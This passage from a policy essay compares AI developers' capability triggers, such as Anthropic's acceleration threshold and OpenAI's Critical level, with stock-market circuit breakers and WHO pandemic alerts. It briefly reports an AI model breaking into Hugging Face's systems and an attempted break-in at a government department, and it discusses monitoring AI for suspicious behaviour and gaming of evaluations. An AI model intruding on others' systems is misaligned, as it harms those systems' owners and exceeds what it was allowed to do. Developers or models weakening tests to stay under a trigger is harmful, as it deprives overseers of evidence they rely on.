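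Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and expressly not on its observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, which is nowhere near replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, while the filing is about the pace across models. Still, anyone who read only the system card would have concluded that the trigger hadn't fired.

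Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on the observed evidence in METR's study and the wording of the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Within a week, careful readers of much the same evidence had given three answers for when the threshold was met: plausibly by July, by early November based on observed progress, and on 10 November based on expected progress.

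Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A prospectus is an odd place to announce a safety decision, but companies can be liable for omitting important risks from one, and that liability may have encouraged Anthropic to be candid.

### What the declaration obliges

The declaration doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold:

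- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by people or by AI systems;
- assess its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at breaking its own safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined;
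- report on progress, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

These are mostly plans for new work, and the policy sets no deadline for any of it. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security against the strongest attackers outside any safety agreement and a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not cause a catastrophe. It says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

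Two firmer duties apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic must then get an outside review of a significantly redacted Risk Report, and must delay when it has a clear lead but no strong safety argument.

But Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its rate of progress and has not said that any particular model crosses it. It could therefore argue that it has no highly capable model yet and that neither duty applies. However, the policy's description of the threshold as "intended to reflect" the definition of highly capable models supports the opposite reading. A drafter who uses the pace of progress as a trigger should attach the duties to the company, since that pace isn't a property of any one model.

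The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, should show which reading Anthropic adopts. The release pause Amodei announced on 30 November went well beyond what the declaration required.

### "Observe or expect"

The policy says "observe or expect", so Anthropic could declare the threshold met before its data clearly showed a doubling. This wording makes sense because, as Zinner points out, researchers have already done the work behind faster progress by the time it shows up in benchmark scores. Suppose progress doubles overnight and a company tracks its average over the past year. The average will be 1.5 times the old rate after six months and will take a full year to reach 2. Company-wide logging and better security also take time to build, so a trigger based on the average will fire too late.

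In practice, the words "or expect" gave Anthropic little or no extra time. It could reasonably have expected a doubling in August, when its private estimate was just below two, progress had recently accelerated, and it had increasingly capable models to help with research. It made the declaration almost three months later, after METR had already put the observed pace at about twice the old one. If the July models had crossed the threshold, the declaration was nearly four months late.

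Outsiders can't check the expectation either. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Forecasts of future models' results were among the material METR could not discuss publicly. The policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be, so nobody could have shown in August that Anthropic was obliged to act.

Forecasts of this kind have also been poor. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration. A trigger based on these forecasts would have missed the acceleration.

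So far, "or expect" has mainly given Anthropic discretion. Anthropic used it to treat the threshold as met when it could have argued that 1.9 is less than 2. That counts in its favour, although reporting faster progress may not have put off investors. The phrase would constrain Anthropic more if the policy specified a probability and a period. For example, Anthropic could treat the threshold as met once its forecasters put at least a 30% chance on progress over the next six months being double the baseline rate. An outside reviewer could record each forecast and later compare it with the result.

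### Signs that come earlier

Better indicators would reduce the need for forecasts. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or predict the automation of AI research, and calls for more systematic collection of indicators. It also cautions that new data may not resolve disagreements about the future, because people start from different assumptions about how AI research works. METR's review of the February report recommended two indicators, algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the inputs to research.

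Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what the increase implies for research, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

A simple case shows why the two can differ so much. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and AI makes that half eight times faster. They would finish the same work in about 56% of the time, making them only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double their speed.

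| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Whether researchers would hand over whole jobs | Small samples, leading questions and poor judgement of one's own speed |
| Code merged per engineer | Changes in working practice within weeks | Counts quantity, and coding is only part of research |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Better methods, separate from extra computation | Doesn't show whether people or AI found the methods |
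| Spending on research inputs | Whether staff or computation might explain a speed-up | Says nothing about results |
| Growth in a capability index | The pace across many models | Lags behind the research and depends on the choice of tests |
| Forecast of the next model's results | What may happen before release | The developer makes the forecast and can keep it private |

The rows are more informative when read together. If code output and algorithmic efficiency both rise quickly while staff numbers and research compute grow as before, automation is a likely cause, and a reviewer can notice this before the next model is finished. If research compute rises just as fast, the cause is much less clear.

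Developers have commercial reasons to hide the most useful of these figures. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR (2026) explains that even its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

A pace trigger therefore needs a reviewer who can see the private figures and publish a verdict without disclosing them. METR's terms have moved in that direction. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of the February report but didn't use it. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

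## Learning from stock-market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when stock prices, which everyone can see, fall by a set amount. American exchanges have had one for the whole market since 1988. Regulators loosened it after it halted trading too easily and tightened it after it failed to halt trading when it should have.

The exchanges adopted circuit breakers because of the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or almost 23%. The next day, trading in many shares stopped without any plan, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading on their own. A presidential task force preferred halts agreed in advance to "circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", as Levitt (1998) recalled in *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (the SEC,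 which regulates American stock markets). A halt gives traders time to take in the news and find buyers, though prices may fall further afterwards.

### The rule today

The market-wide rule measures how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
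| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. The exchanges convert the percentages into index points every day, according to the SEC's investor page *Stock market circuit breakers*. If the index closes at 6,000, the Level 1 threshold for the next day is 5,580. If it then closes at 5,700, the threshold moves to 5,301.

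An index of 500 companies can barely move when a few of them collapse. If five of 500 equally weighted shares lost 60% of their value, the index would fall by only 0.6%. A second rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, therefore sets a band around each share's recent price and prevents trades outside it. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the bands that the SEC approved in 2012 let prices move up to 5% from their level over the previous five minutes for the largest companies and 10% for most others, with double those limits around the opening and the close. If a price stays at the edge of its band, trading in that share can pause for five minutes.

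### How fixed points went stale

The first market-wide triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow. In October 1988 the index stood at 2,137, so a 250-point fall was about 12%. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage.

| Date | First trigger | Equivalent fall | Second trigger | Equivalent fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points | 12% | 400 points | 19% |
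| July 1996 | 250 points | 4.5% | 400 points | 7% |
| January 1997 | 250 points | 3.7% | 400 points | 5.9% |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 points | 4.5% | 550 points | 7.1% |

The government working group that proposed the triggers foresaw this. In 1988 it expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12% and 20%, but the exchanges did not change them for more than eight years. In 1995 and 1996 the SEC urged the exchanges to raise the triggers, and in one of those warnings it said that trading should stop only during declines of "historic proportions" (*SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*, Los Angeles Times).

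The exchanges finally raised the triggers in early 1997, but only by about 40%, to 350 and 550 points. The Dow had more than tripled since 1988, so restoring the first trigger to its original 12% would have taken about 800 points. Everyone involved knew the triggers were too low, yet the exchanges closed only a small part of the gap.

The rule first halted trading on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, and trading stopped until 3:06 p.m. The Dow had already fallen by at least that percentage on 11 days since 1945. By 3:30 p.m. it was down 550 points, and the market closed 30 minutes early.

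Staff interviewed the most active trading firms for the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), and all of them said the first trigger was too low. Trading had been orderly, and most firms waited for the halt to end. One lost more than $1 million because the early close kept it from getting out of an options position. The Dow regained 4.7% the next day. This was a false alarm caused by outdated trigger levels, since a 12% fall that day would have been about 930 points.

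In April 1998 the exchanges switched to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, which they converted into points every quarter. The 10% level was initially about 900 points. Levitt had compared the 10% and 20% levels with the Dow's record since 1915 and found that only the crashes of 1929 and 1987 would have set them off. This was good evidence that the new rule would rarely fire without cause, but much weaker evidence that it would fire whenever a halt was needed.

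### The record since 1998

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the market fell 9% and then rebounded. The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trigger because its first threshold was a 10% fall. Yet more than 300 securities had traded at prices at least 60% lower, according to *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a review for the British government. The exchange operator IEX recalls in *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020) a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better.

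The SEC approved the first single-stock halts that June. In 2012 it approved the present market-wide levels, replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 and shortened the first halt to 15 minutes. The new first level, 7%, was about the size of the 1997 fall that traders had considered too small to justify a halt. A trigger that low is easier to defend when the halt lasts only 15 minutes and can't close the market early, because a false alarm does less harm.

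On 24 August 2015 the single-stock rule halted trading in many shares and funds, but the S&P 500 fell by less than 6% and the market-wide rule was not triggered. The company that calculates the index later began using prices from all the exchanges, which changed the indicator while the percentages in the rule stayed the same. The New York Stock Exchange believes this made the index more accurate by March 2020.

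The market-wide rule next fired in March 2020, on four days in less than two weeks:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges and several large trading firms studied these halts and concluded in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. The SEC made the rule permanent the following year but was less sure that the halts had calmed the market. Its order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), notes that three of the halts came so soon after the opening that nobody could compare volatility before and after. Volatility also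 normally falls after the first part of the day, even without a halt.

Another study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, but that the halts also brought in buyers for the hardest-hit shares. It concluded that halts help to stabilise markets. The SEC's caution still seems right, because halts happen only on days that are already extreme, and the rule stopped trading on just five days in the 34 years to 2022. Although exchanges record every trade, regulators couldn't establish whether the halts had calmed the markets.

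China had a much worse experience. Its exchanges introduced a circuit breaker at the start of January 2016, after sharp sell-offs in 2015 (Fortune, *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week*, 2020). A 5% fall paused trading, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Falling prices triggered the rule on 4 and 7 January, and *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines those two days. The authorities suspended the rule within the week.

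### The magnet effect

One explanation for China's failure is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins and so trigger it. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Suppose investors plan to sell $3 billion of shares over three hours, and buyers will take $1 billion an hour at about the current price. If the investors fear a halt, they may try to sell everything in the first hour, and the price then has to drop to attract more buyers.

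*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the effect mathematically. In the model, volatility rises sharply and trading surges as prices approach the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. The paper reports that market data support the model. According to MIT Sloan, where Chen teaches, those data were prices of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that a circuit breaker also tends to lower share prices.

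The evidence from 1997 differs between the two triggers. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the first trigger and then recovered about 70 points, so the magnet effect can't have been very strong. Before the second trigger, shares in large companies were falling by 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.03% before the first and 0.01% that morning. Virtually all the firms that SEC staff interviewed reported a strong magnet effect before the second trigger. But the firms couldn't separate the effect of the trigger itself from that of the early close it would cause, and the staff refused to draw a firm conclusion from one afternoon.

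Data from Chinese index futures also support the theory. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found that prices became more likely to fall when a halt was close. Its corresponding author works at the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's research institute, so the finding did not come from an outside critic who was looking for it.

The exchanges' working group found no magnet effect in March 2020, arguing that prices kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to either 7% or 13%. This is some evidence against a magnet effect at 13%, which the market never reached, but little evidence against one at 7%. On 16 March the market hit 7% one second after opening, so traders had no time to react to the approaching halt. Only the halt of 18 March came after hours of ordinary trading.

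More direct evidence against the magnet effect comes from WFE Research, part of the World Federation of Exchanges, which found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before the 2020 halts. Although the federation's members run the exchanges that use circuit breakers, the study did examine behaviour before the halts, when a magnet effect should appear.

These results may be compatible. The clearest signs of a magnet effect come from rules whose second trigger was close to the first and ended trading for the day. The two levels were 2.6 percentage points apart in New York in 1997 and two points apart in China. Today's American levels are six points apart, and the second one only pauses trading. A nearby trigger with a severe consequence probably gives people more reason to rush to trade, but the comparison is only suggestive because it covers so few markets.

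### Percentages can go stale too

South Korea's circuit breaker triggers at falls of 8%, 15% and 20%. The first two levels stop trading for 20 minutes, and the third closes the market (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). On 6 November 2026, the Korea Exchange used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

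Using a percentage did protect the Korean rule from one kind of drift. In late July, 8% of the main Korean index, the KOSPI, was about 540 points. By 23 November the index had fallen so far that 540 points was 12% of it, so a trigger fixed at 540 points would have become much harder to reach.

But percentage triggers don't adjust for how much prices usually move. An 8% fall is eight times the usual daily move when an index typically moves 1% a day, but less than three times when it typically moves 3%, and halts then become fairly common. An exchange could scale its triggers to recent volatility, but then it would tolerate larger falls just as the market became more dangerous. Whether Korea's ten halts were false alarms depends on whether the rule should pick out historic crashes or pause trading during any steep fall.

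Trading hours are also changing. American exchanges expect to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026, but single-stock price bands don't apply outside the regular trading day. The exchanges have proposed bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. The filing from the LULD Plan, through which the exchanges run the single-stock rule, gives the same starting date for the bands. The exchanges noticed that the rule no longer fitted trading hours before an accident forced them to.

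### What an AI trigger can borrow

The strongest lesson is to recalculate triggers automatically where possible. Updates to the 1988 triggers depended on reviews and agreement among the exchanges, and the triggers stayed the same while the index tripled. Today's levels change every day without anyone making a decision. An AI rule can work similarly if it compares each new model with the previous year's best model on the same tests.

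A moving level suits a trigger that decides which models to examine first. Using one to decide which models are dangerous would allow the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes. A 7% fall probably strains a market about as much when the index is at 2,000 as when it is at 6,000, but a dangerous model doesn't become safer because other models catch up.

Graded responses carry over well to AI. Korea has an even milder step before its first halt. If index futures fall by 5% for at least a minute, the exchange suspends program trading (the automated buying and selling of groups of shares) for five minutes. It did so in two consecutive sessions in November (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports the second). An AI developer could likewise restrict a model's internet access before stopping training altogether.

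The steps need to be far enough apart for people to respond. In 1997, traders had 24 minutes between the end of the first halt and the start of the second. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in just over six months, which is too short if the safeguards for Critical take a year to build.

Developers may also change their behaviour near an AI trigger. A developer who expects a halt at the next level could rush a release or start a large training run early, much as traders sell early when they expect a trading halt. A rule can remove the benefit of rushing by covering models already released and training runs already under way. It can also attach only a mild duty to the first level, so that developers have little reason to avoid crossing it. Unlike a trader, a developer may be able to stay just below the line by weakening its own tests, and the record of circuit breakers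 offers no evidence on how to prevent that.

American exchanges also have to study near misses. They must report to the SEC within six months of any market-wide halt and review the rule after any market fall of more than 5%, even if trading never stopped. An AI company could likewise review its triggers whenever a model comes close to one, and some of those reviews would reveal models that should have set off a trigger but didn't.

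Exchanges also rehearse their circuit breakers. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminds firms of a test on 11 April 2026, and some firms must join at least one such test a year. OpenAI, by contrast, had to work out much of its response to Astra after the trigger had fired. A rehearsal would probably have shown earlier that its response plan was incomplete.

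### Where the comparison fails

A stock index changes from second to second as people trade, and anyone can watch it, so an exchange can say that the market crossed the line at 9:34:13. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to deciding that it was, and outsiders couldn't follow the evidence in the meantime. A developer can easily keep a test result secret for a month. Someone drafting an AI trigger can copy a circuit breaker's percentages and schedule, but has to arrange separately for someone to take the measurement and disclose it.

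The market-wide rule also stops every American stock and options exchange at once. If only one exchange stopped, traders could send their orders to another. An AI company's own trigger stops only that company, which is why Anthropic objects to pausing alone. A law could bind all the developers in one country, though not their foreign competitors.

Mistakes are also much easier to undo in a stock market. A needless halt usually lasts 15 minutes, while OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks. The difference is even greater when a needed halt fails. Prices recovered within about 20 minutes in the flash crash, and exchanges cancelled roughly 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts of March 2020 had begun. A developer can't take back instructions that a model has already given to an attacker, or recover every copy of a stolen model.

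## Learning from pandemic alert levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used two kinds of trigger for epidemics. One was a scale of influenza phases that rose as a virus spread. The other is a declaration by WHO's director-general that an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO often has to act on incomplete reports from governments that would rather not disclose an outbreak, so it is a closer analogy for an AI regulator than a stock exchange is.

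### Phases that measured spread

WHO revised its influenza phases in April 2009, the month in which a new H1N1 virus, or "swine flu", came to its attention.

| Phase | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | No flu virus circulating in animals has reportedly infected people |
| 2 | A flu virus circulating in animals has infected people |
| 3 | An animal virus, or a mixture of animal and human viruses, causes scattered cases or small clusters but can't sustain outbreaks among people |
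| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community |
| 5 | It sustains such outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region |
| 6 | It also does so in at least one country in another region |

Spread in three countries could therefore be enough for phase 6, a full pandemic. The number of deaths did not affect the phase.

WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 two days later. In May, several governments, including Britain's and Japan's, urged it to consider severity before moving to phase 6. WHO did not declare phase 6 until 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases. On the same day, it described the pandemic as moderate in severity.

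Governments had tied expensive decisions to the phases. Several European countries had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6, and others placed large orders that summer. France ordered 94 million doses but cancelled 50 million in January 2010, after fewer than one person in ten had come forward for vaccination. Part of the surplus arose because planners had expected each person to need two doses and one proved to be enough, which had nothing to do with the trigger.

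Critics called the pandemic a false alarm. People's Health Movement's *13.02 Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* mentions allegations that WHO over-reacted because of lobbying by vaccine manufacturers. Some of the experts who helped write WHO's flu guidance had done paid work for drug companies. WHO added to the suspicion in May 2009 when it removed from its website a statement that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The phase definitions had never included severity, but to outsiders it looked as if WHO had lowered its threshold for declaring a pandemic.

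Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from H1N1. Researchers later estimated that it killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year, which is similar to an ordinary flu season, although the people who died were much younger than usual. Phase 6 correctly described the spread of the virus. It was a false alarm only for governments that had treated it as a measure of severity, which their contracts gave them reason to do.

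### What the reviewers changed

WHO asked a committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine, to examine its response to the H1N1 pandemic. IP-Watch's *Committee nears final review of WHO performance on H1N1 pandemic* (2011) reported that the committee's preliminary findings cleared WHO of malfeasance. The final report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), also cleared WHO but criticised it for needlessly complex pandemic phases, for lacking a consistent measure of severity, and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. WHO had meant to shield the advisers from outside pressure, but the secrecy made it impossible to check whether they had conflicts of interest.

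The committee concluded that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic. This was a useful corrective to the easy lesson from H1N1 that WHO should be slower to raise the alarm.

WHO's member states endorsed all 15 of the committee's recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*, but carrying them out took longer. One was to create an emergency fund that WHO could draw on immediately. CIDRAP's *Fineberg* reported that, five years after the pandemic, Fineberg knew of no steps towards creating it. WHO set up a fund in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had shown the need for one.

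In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It also told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments instead of the global phase. Severity was now judged separately, by how easily a virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how much it strains health services and society. A country with no cases therefore doesn't have to start an expensive programme because of outbreaks elsewhere. But a government that is slow to act can now say its own assessment justified waiting, and an assessment is harder to dispute than a phase number.

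### Four questions for an unknown disease

The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report outbreaks to WHO, originally relied on a list of named diseases that became outdated. PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) recounts that the 1969 version covered six diseases and that later amendments cut these to cholera, yellow fever and plague. The list did not include SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, when it spread between countries in 2003.

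The 2005 revision kept a list but added questions that work for any disease. Annex 2, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces, sorts events in three ways. Countries must always report smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS and human infection with a new subtype of influenza. They must always assess certain other diseases, such as cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. They must also assess any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows the cause. For the second and third groups, officials ask four questions:

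- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers lead to a notification, so the bar is low. The annex's examples lower it further. For instance, cases among health workers point towards a serious impact, and an unknown cause makes an event unusual. Even a request for information from foreign journalists can count towards the fourth question.

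These questions concern a disease's effects, so officials can use them to detect one that nobody has named. If several nurses at one hospital die of an unidentified fever within a week, the first two answers are yes, and officials can report the deaths before a laboratory finds the cause.

The bar for reporting to WHO can be low, as it can for an AI trigger that only starts a review. WHO generally doesn't share a report with other countries until certain conditions apply, such as confirmed international spread, so a false alarm does the reporting country little harm. The director-general decides separately whether there is an emergency. An emergency must be an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through international spread and may need a coordinated response.

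### The wrong test in Bunia

The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 shows how looking for a named danger can fail. In mid-April, deaths in the north-east of the country led health officials to suspect Ebola, according to Michigan Public (2026). A laboratory in Bunia tested the first samples on 30 April with GeneXpert, an automated machine, and found no Ebola. More samples tested negative a couple of weeks later.

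The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a different species from the one behind most earlier Ebola outbreaks. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that the most widely used field test detects only the more common species. The result would therefore have been negative whether or not patients had Bundibugyo.

WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days. On a plain reading of Annex 2, that was enough to answer yes to two of its questions, while results from the Ebola test were still falsely reassuring. A national laboratory confirmed the virus with a broader test on 15 May. In its first outbreak report, WHO (2026) described a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and confirmation, although the dates it gives are less than three weeks apart.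 The gap is about four weeks if counted from the officials' first suspicions.

AI evaluators can make the same mistake with a rule-out evaluation. If they test whether a model can help make known viruses, a poor score doesn't show that it can't help design a new one.

### The record of declarations

Directors-general declared nine emergencies between 2009 and May 2026.

| Emergency | First warning | Declaration | Interval |
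|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009: United States reports two cases | 25 April 2009 | 7 days |
| Polio | No single date | 5 May 2014 | – |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014: WHO reports Guinea's outbreak | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Microcephaly linked to Zika | 30 October 2015: Brazil reports a rise in cases | 1 February 2016 | 94 days |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018: Congo declares an outbreak | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
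| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019: WHO learns of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022: Britain reports a case | 23 July 2022 | 77 days |
| Mpox, with a new strain | 23 November 2023: WHO bulletin on unusual spread in Congo | 14 August 2024 | 265 days |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026: WHO receives an alert | 17 May 2026 | 12 days |

Excluding polio, the median interval is about 12 weeks. These intervals depend on what counts as the first warning, and some outbreaks became international emergencies only months after they began. The table also omits decisions not to declare an emergency. A committee on MERS, another respiratory disease, met ten times from 2013 to 2015 without recommending a declaration, and MERS never became a pandemic.

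WHO declared the 2014 Ebola epidemic an emergency too late. By early August, the epidemic had killed more than 900 people in four countries, and Médecins Sans Frontières had warned in June that it was out of control. WHO had case counts as an indicator, but internal emails that journalists later obtained showed that officials had worried about angering the affected governments and damaging their economies. An independent panel concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable and recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could mobilise help before it was ready to declare an emergency.

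During the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, the World Health Organization's advisers met three times without recommending that it declare an international emergency, partly because they feared that other countries would close their borders. By the fourth meeting, more than 1,600 people had died. AI developers with a product to sell face a similar temptation to delay declaring that a model has reached a capability trigger.

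In 2026, WHO acted much faster. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency two days after the laboratory confirmed the virus. He said three days later that it was the first time a director-general had done so before convening an emergency committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

The early declaration didn't contain the epidemic. Congo had 51 confirmed cases on 20 May and 5,794 by 26 August. By 17 November it had 11,613, with 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Fighting in the region kept health workers away from patients, and no vaccine or treatment for this species was approved when the outbreak began. Uganda, where the virus arrived from Congo, controlled it quickly. A prompt trigger isn't enough without the means to respond, though nobody can tell how much worse a later declaration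 would have been.

### A committee with only two choices

When the emergency committee on COVID-19 first met, on 22 and 23 January 2020, China had reported 557 cases, and members disagreed about whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. Several thought it was too early and objected that the rules allowed only a yes or a no. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. A week later, China had 7,711 confirmed cases, and the committee recommended declaring an emergency.

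An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. It was more critical of how little many governments did in February, after the declaration. Some reacted strongly only after 11 March, when WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect under the Regulations. They had apparently been waiting for a stronger signal than the emergency declaration the Regulations provided.

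A middle level would have given the divided committee a useful option in January. But the committee that declined three times to recommend a declaration for eastern Congo might have chosen a middle level each time and delayed the full declaration even longer. A middle level therefore needs real duties and a date for the next decision.

### The new top level

Countries began to revise the Regulations because COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses in them (Berman and Sharma, 2024). Negotiators considered adding an "early action alert" below the emergency level, but the amendments they adopted in June 2024 instead added a new level above it.

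A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also have exceeded the capacity of those countries' health systems, or be at high risk of exceeding it, and have caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of causing it. Finally, the event must require rapid, fair and more closely coordinated international action, involving all parts of government and society. The new level took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025.

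This definition fixes the main fault of the 2009 phases, because a mild virus that spread everywhere would probably not meet it. But the articles on WHO's response mostly give WHO the same powers and duties in a pandemic emergency as in an ordinary one. The new level is mainly a stronger signal, which may still help if governments wait for such a signal before acting.

The 2026 Ebola epidemic was an early test of the new level. WHO could declare an emergency and say in the same sentence that it was not a pandemic emergency. In late May it also rated the risk "very high" for Congo, "high" for Uganda and neighbouring countries, and "low" for the rest of the world, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). A distant government could see the event was serious without concluding it had to start buying vaccines.

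### Using the model for AI

The most useful thing for a drafter to copy is Annex 2's combination of a list with open questions. The American state laws on AI incidents have only a list, and the break-in at Hugging Face could easily fall outside it. Questions about effects would have caught it:

| Annex 2 asks about | An AI version | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact | Did the model cause serious harm, or show that it could? | Yes: it broke into another company's systems |
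| An unusual or unexpected event | Did the model do something its developer had not predicted? | Yes: OpenAI had underestimated it |
| International spread | Could other users or models soon do the same? | Probably |
| Travel or trade restrictions | Might other organisations have to suspend services or change their defences? | Probably |

If two answers were yes, the developer would have to send a confidential report to a regulator within a day. "Unexpected" is a good indicator for AI because nobody has to foresee the danger. However, the developer judges what counts as unexpected, so it should have to record its predictions before testing each model.

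An AI rule should also separate spread, meaning how many people can use a capability, from severity, meaning how much harm one use could do. If only one unreleased model has a dangerous capability, the developer can still contain it with better security. If anyone can download a model with that capability, it can no longer be contained, and money is better spent on outside defences, such as fixing vulnerable software. A single trigger for both spread and severity would sometimes lead to the wrong response, as phase 6 did in countries that bought too much vaccine.

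WHO didn't adopt the middle level that its advisers requested, but AI developers have good reasons to use one. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" closely resembles the position of the COVID-19 committee in January 2020. OpenAI abandoned its own Medium level in 2025. A developer that can't decide whether a model is dangerous could restrict access to it, tell the regulator and set a date to decide again.

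Several of WHO's procedural rules would transfer easily to AI. An affected country can present its case to the emergency committee but can't ask it to postpone a meeting. WHO can act on reports from outsiders, and the country concerned then has 24 hours to give an initial reply and share what it knows. If AI law had such a rule, OpenAI would have had to respond promptly to Transluce's report about an attempted break-in at the Department of Education. WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. A safer rule for AI safeguards would require a review after three months but keep them in force until someone decides to lift them.

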